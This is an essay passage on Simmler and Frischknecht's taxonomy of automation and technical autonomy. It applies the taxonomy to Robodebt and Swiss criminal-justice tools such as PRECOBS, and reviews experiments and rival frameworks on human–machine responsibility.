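The software was simple. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission calling it "extremely rigid" and describing a system of business rules that could not depart from defined actions. It would be at autonomy level 1 for anyone who could read the rules, but it might be at level 2 for the recipients, who, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, got no insight into how the amounts were calculated.

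Its automation level was high from the agency's side, since the commission found that debts based on wrong data went out "with no review". The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) points out that the checking had passed to the people who received the letters. They had to contest debts through a complicated online portal. If they count as "the human" in the collaboration, they had something like a veto, but it was very hard to use.

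Read literally, the tiers would have required few precautions for Robodebt. The scheme had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The commission concluded that removing the human element had been "a key factor in the harm". Anyone could have traced the rules, but they did this damage because the agency applied them to a huge number of people without checking the results.

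Managers could avoid the problem by keeping the axes separate, so that the degree of automation determines the precautions and the degree of autonomy determines the monitoring. Someone would then have had to review each Robodebt debt notice before it went out. But Robodebt might still have had too little monitoring, because Simmler and Frischknecht link monitoring and explanation to autonomy, and the system had hardly any. After the scheme failed, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended both, calling for plain-language explanations of automated decisions, access to the rules for independent experts, and a body to monitor and audit such systems.

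Neither scale measures how much harm a wrong decision can do or whether the decision is lawful. Simmler and Frischknecht acknowledge that no general taxonomy can determine whether a task is suitable for automation and autonomy, and that someone must judge this separately. Australia's Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that the averaging proposed for Robodebt did not comply with legislation, as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts. An official approving each letter might have caught some of the wrong debts, but could not have made the method lawful.

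## How the taxonomy has been used, tested and disputed

Simmler and Frischknecht left open for later research whether the levels affect how people perceive a machine, how much they trust it and what they decide with its help. Frischknecht tested part of this in two online experiments, both on the autonomy scale.

### How people see a more autonomous machine

In the first experiment, Frischknecht (2021) had 288 participants read short descriptions of technical systems at different levels of autonomy, then measured how much warmth, competence, agency and experience they attributed to the systems. Psychologists use warmth and competence to describe how people judge one another. Warmth is roughly whether someone means well, and competence is whether they are good at what they do. Agency here means the capacity to plan and act, and experience means the capacity to feel. Both describe how much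 of a mind people see in something. Participants attributed more competence and agency to the more autonomous systems, but autonomy made no difference to warmth or experience.

Greater autonomy therefore made the machines seem more competent, but no friendlier and no more able to feel. Other experiments fit this pattern. When 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither, sentience did more than autonomy to make them see a mind in it and give it moral consideration, while autonomy did more to make it seem threatening.

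Frischknecht's second experiment put 341 participants in organisational decision-making scenarios. They were more willing to rely on systems with high autonomy than on those with low autonomy. According to *Technical autonomy in human-machine collaboration*, the effect in both experiments was particularly evident when the system was described as adaptive (level 4) or as adaptive and open (level 5).

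This evidence supports the upper part of the scale better than the lower part. Perceptions seem to shift once a machine can learn, as Simmler and Frischknecht expected. There is less sign that people care much whether a machine's weightings are hidden (level 2) or whether it contains a chance factor (level 3). Lawyers may still need those two levels, because hidden weightings and chance affect how easily an investigator can reconstruct a mistake.

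It is also unclear whether participants were responding to autonomy itself. "It learns from experience" sounds like praise, and people may rate a learning system as competent simply because learning usually brings improvement. An experimenter could test this by describing a system that learns but whose every step a user can trace. The five levels do not include such a system, so an experiment that follows them cannot separate the two explanations.

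Frischknecht's participants were more willing to rely on the systems that Simmler and Frischknecht think need the closest monitoring. If a hospital replaces a rule-based diagnostic program with one that learns, its physicians may therefore check the advice less, just as checking it becomes harder. Frischknecht concluded that organisations should introduce autonomous systems with caution.

*Hazardous machinery* (2024), which compared robots with non-autonomous machines, suggests that people see a robot's autonomy as something like human agency and therefore blame the robot. Yet hardly any of the 799 students in Simmler's survey held a machine criminally responsible. The two findings are compatible, since a person can blame a robot without thinking it should be prosecuted.

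### The scales in Swiss criminal justice

In 2021, Simmler and Frischknecht applied their approach to the law in a German-language chapter with Regina Weder, "Legal proceedings as socio-technical systems: a taxonomy of how humans and machines work together in applying the law" (title translated). It is one of the foundational chapters in Simmler's *Smart Criminal Justice*, an open-access collection on technology in police work, criminal justice and the penal system.

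Legal proceedings easily count as a socio-technical system, but they are long, and a program's role can change along the way. It might pick out a suspect's messages for the police, play no part in the trial, and then help decide how closely the prison should assess the convicted person. A single automation level for the whole proceedings would hide these differences, so it would be better to rate each step separately.

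A study of the Swiss criminal justice system, summarised in Simmler and Canova's *The Rise of Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System*, shows how much depends on this choice. Between April 2019 and February 2020, the researchers held 25 interviews with 32 people from 14 cantons, the states that run most Swiss policing. Twenty-one of them worked for the police and 11 in the penal system. Another 23 people answered by email, which extended the overview of tools to 25 of the 26 cantons.

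Simmler and Canova report that most of the technology showed "low degrees of automation and technical autonomy". The full account of the study cites the taxonomy for this rating but does not assign any individual tool to a numbered level. The general rating makes sense because many of the tools were digital checklists, most of the assessment instruments followed fixed rules or simple linear models, and the interviewees insisted that people made the decisions.

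The study nevertheless describes several tools in enough detail to try placing them in the taxonomy. The independent placements below use the published definitions.

| Tool | Where in use | Task | Automation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRECOBS | Three cantons | Marks areas where another burglary is likely | 1 at most | 1, 4 or no level |
| Dynamic Risk Analysis System | At least five cantons had acquired it | Estimates the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner | 1 at most | 2 |
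| Triage tool | Penal system, all cantons | Sorts offenders into groups A, B and C | 2 to 4 | 1 or 2 |
| IBM Watson Content Analyzer | Some police corps | Finds patterns in large amounts of seized data | 1 at most | 2 or 4 |

PRECOBS is at automation level 1 "at most" because it recommends no action. It compares each reported burglary with lists of criteria that make a repeat nearby more or less likely, and the police decide whether to send a patrol. The program performs most of the task of forecasting burglaries but contributes only one piece of information to the task of preventing them. Simmler and Frischknecht tell users of the taxonomy to identify the function a system fulfils, but the same program can serve both a narrow function and a broad one, and its automation level may differ between them.

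The autonomy of PRECOBS is even harder to classify. The study calls it a "learning" system because it adds its successful predictions to its data, although its forecasts follow if–then rules that people entered beforehand. Two of the three users said they clearly understood how it worked, and one found it not fully transparent. PRECOBS would be at level 1 if judged only by its rules, but at level 4 if the growth of its dataset counts as learning. The taxonomy has no level for a system that learns and that users can also trace.

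The Dynamic Risk Analysis System, by contrast, is a clear example of level 2. Users answer 39 questions, each with a risk score from 0 to 5, and at least 50 interacting rules turn the answers into an overall score and four partial results. The rules are fixed, but the interviewees knew nothing about the detailed weighting.

Most of them were still convinced that they could easily trace how such tools worked. A manager who asked these users the taxonomy's first question would hear "yes" and record level 1. The manager would get a better answer by giving them a finished assessment and asking why the score was not lower. Because Simmler and Frischknecht designed the scales for people without technical training, users' confidence in their own understanding is likely to cause regular errors.

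The triage tool fits the general finding of low automation least well. It adds up weighted answers from an offender's police file and criminal record, and the total determines the offender's group. Simmler and Canova write that it "automatically determines" whether an offender needs further assessment. Its automation level is 2 if staff must confirm the result, 3 if they can only overrule it and 4 if they are merely informed of it. Experts take over after this step, but they may never see an offender whom the tool has screened out.

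Even with tools at low levels of the taxonomy, the authorities had other problems that had little to do with how complicated a tool is. Most of the tools had been evaluated only by their developers, and the legal basis for predicting which individuals might turn violent was uncertain.

### When the tool and the user disagree

Many interviewees valued a tool because it gave them confidence when it confirmed what they already thought, and because it helped them justify a decision to others. An officer who wants to withdraw someone's firearms licence, for example, needs more than a personal impression that the person is dangerous, and a risk score can provide that support. But when asked what they would do if the tool contradicted them, almost all the interviewees said they would trust their gut feeling.

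The researchers called this the "gut-feeling paradox" and asked whether such tools have any effect or merely provide "pseudo-legitimation". Their question is directly relevant to the automation scale, which records what the human is able to do but not how they use that ability.

Suppose an officer assesses 100 people with a program that proposes a single risk rating, which the officer may approve or reject. The officer's own assessment matches the program's in 90 cases and differs in ten. If the officer rejects the program's rating in all ten, the outcomes are the same as without the program, although the records show 90% agreement. If the officer approves it in all ten, the program has changed ten outcomes. Both arrangements are at automation level 2. An auditor could distinguish them by having officers record their own assessment before they see the program's, then examining the ten disagreements.

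A tool can also influence professionals in ways that their disagreements with it do not show. Interviewees said the checklists made them consider every relevant factor and give reasons, and gave different cantons a common vocabulary. A questionnaire can therefore shape a gut feeling before it produces a score. The interviews also record what people said they would do, and professionals have an obvious motive to describe themselves as independent of their software. Frischknecht's experiment on reliance suggests a different conclusion, although its participants responded to written scenarios and most of the Swiss tools were too simple to count as adaptive.

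A court can still sensibly start with formal control, but it is weak evidence of who made the decision. It is weaker still if the officer had four minutes per case or a superior who expected an explanation for every departure from the score.

### Grading the user's role

All of these applications come from Simmler, Frischknecht and their colleagues. Later writers on criminal law have also used their argument for having two scales, which is that levels of automation leave out a machine's independence from its operator and its creator, but without rating any systems on them. A more demanding test would have people who did not design the taxonomy rate the same systems separately and report where they disagreed. PRECOBS would be a good system to include.

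Several other schemes grade similar systems by different criteria. On the scale from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States, the human is primary at level 2 and the machine at level 3. The human supervises at level 4 and is no longer involved at level 5. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, likewise grades the autonomy of AI agents by the role of the user. In Simmler and Frischknecht's terms, both scales measure automation.

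Grading by role has considerable advantages. A company can decide what role its customers will have, and the customers can see whether they have it. It is much harder to establish whether anyone can trace how a large language model reached an answer. For most such models nobody could, so this question is a poor way to tell them apart.

However, a single scale of this kind, like the older automation scales, does not distinguish a fixed script from a learning agent. Simmler and Frischknecht raised a related objection to an earlier German typology by Gransche and colleagues, which matches types of autonomy with types of control and reserves the highest, "normative" type for humans. They found the typology useful but said it does not explain which characteristics make a machine autonomous.

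Research on robots offers Simmler and Frischknecht some support. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* observes that for two decades, when researchers in that field defined autonomy precisely at all, they mostly meant a single scale of human involvement. It also gives an example of how different meanings can cause confusion. If people hesitate to interact with a robot, a researcher who understands autonomy as a lack of user control will suspect that they dislike losing control, while one who understands it as a sophisticated mental faculty will suspect that the robot's intelligence frightens them. A stop button might reassure people in the first case but do little in the second.

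Two scales may not be enough either. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) distinguishes a machine's share of the work from the extent to which it can operate without human intervention. For example, a car might be able to drive itself for an hour even though its owner prefers to steer. The taxonomy's automation scale would show that the owner steers, and its autonomy scale would show whether the car's software is traceable and learns, but neither would show that the car could drive itself, or for how long.

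This missing property matters for safety. Robots that find their own way around a room but keep colliding, so that staff have to rescue them, are less self-sufficient than robots that never need help. Yet both kinds could be at the same level on each of Simmler and Frischknecht's scales, so a buyer would have to ask about reliability separately.

### Teams instead of levels

Some researchers doubt that machine autonomy is the right thing to grade. They argue that humans and machines still differ in kind and complement each other, even though machines can now handle ill-defined problems. They think grading autonomy draws attention away from the collaboration, and that researchers should instead grade how intensively humans and technology work as a team.

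The objection is right that the taxonomy cannot express some differences in how people collaborate with a machine. Two physicians might use the same program and each make the final choice. One enters symptoms, reads the program's list of diagnoses and picks one. The other questions the list, adds a test result, asks what would rule out the second diagnosis and changes the plan twice. The taxonomy puts both physicians at the same level on each scale, although they collaborate with the program quite differently and the second may well catch more errors.

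Simmler and Frischknecht could answer that they never ranked machines by how close they come to replacing people. A calculator is far better than its user at arithmetic, yet it is at their lowest autonomy level. They could add that close teamwork does not make a program traceable. After a fatal misdiagnosis, an investigator would want to know both how the physician and the program had worked together and whether the program would give the same answer again.

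*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes using levels of automation and team design patterns together as a shared language for designing human–machine systems. It focuses on volatile and uncertain environments, where the division of work may need to change within an hour. A level can specify how much the machine does at a given moment, and a pattern can describe how the team members work together. Simmler and Frischknecht's taxonomy can describe the level, but it assumes a fairly stable arrangement and gives no guidance on systems that move between levels during a shift.

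### Can responsibility be divided?

A more radical objection is that agency cannot be divided between a human and a machine at all. In *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner argue that agency emerges from the relations within a human–machine arrangement. They call this "co-agency" and say that therapeutic practices and institutions' automation infrastructure help produce it. In their view, responsibility "cannot be attributed to discrete actors", whether human or digital. They propose examining the arrangement that structured the action rather than looking for isolated culprits.

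Simmler and Frischknecht accept part of this, since they also analyse the socio-technical system as a whole. But they describe a distribution of agency, which implies that each party has a portion, and they expect responsibility to follow those portions. Kropp and Renner also attribute both purposive and determined action to humans and machines, whereas the autonomy scale does not require a machine to have purposes.

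The relational account is most useful for explaining how harm came about. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the physician who approves amoxicillin for the allergic patient, the hospital had cut the night staff, and the program displayed allergies on a separate page and had raised forty false alarms that evening. The taxonomy records none of this, only that the physician could have refused. An inquiry that focused on the physician would probably leave all three conditions in place for the next patient.

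Particular people may still be responsible. If two people carry a piano downstairs and drop it, neither could have carried it alone and neither one's contribution makes sense without the other's, but one may have let go to answer the phone. Interdependence shows that an action was joint. Whether each participant met the standard one could expect of them is a separate and often answerable question. In the hospital, someone cut the staff, someone approved the screen design and someone clicked "approve", and each had different information and alternatives.

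Kropp and Renner could reply that these people acted as they did because of the arrangement, and that singling one out distorts what happened. That reply is strong if every participant behaved reasonably and the combination still killed the patient, and compensation from a common fund might then be fairer than a conviction. But it would excuse too much if one of them was careless. Criminal law in particular needs an individual or an organisation to accuse. If a court found that responsibility lay in the relations between the participants, the judge would have nobody to sentence and no one at the hospital would be obliged to change the screen.
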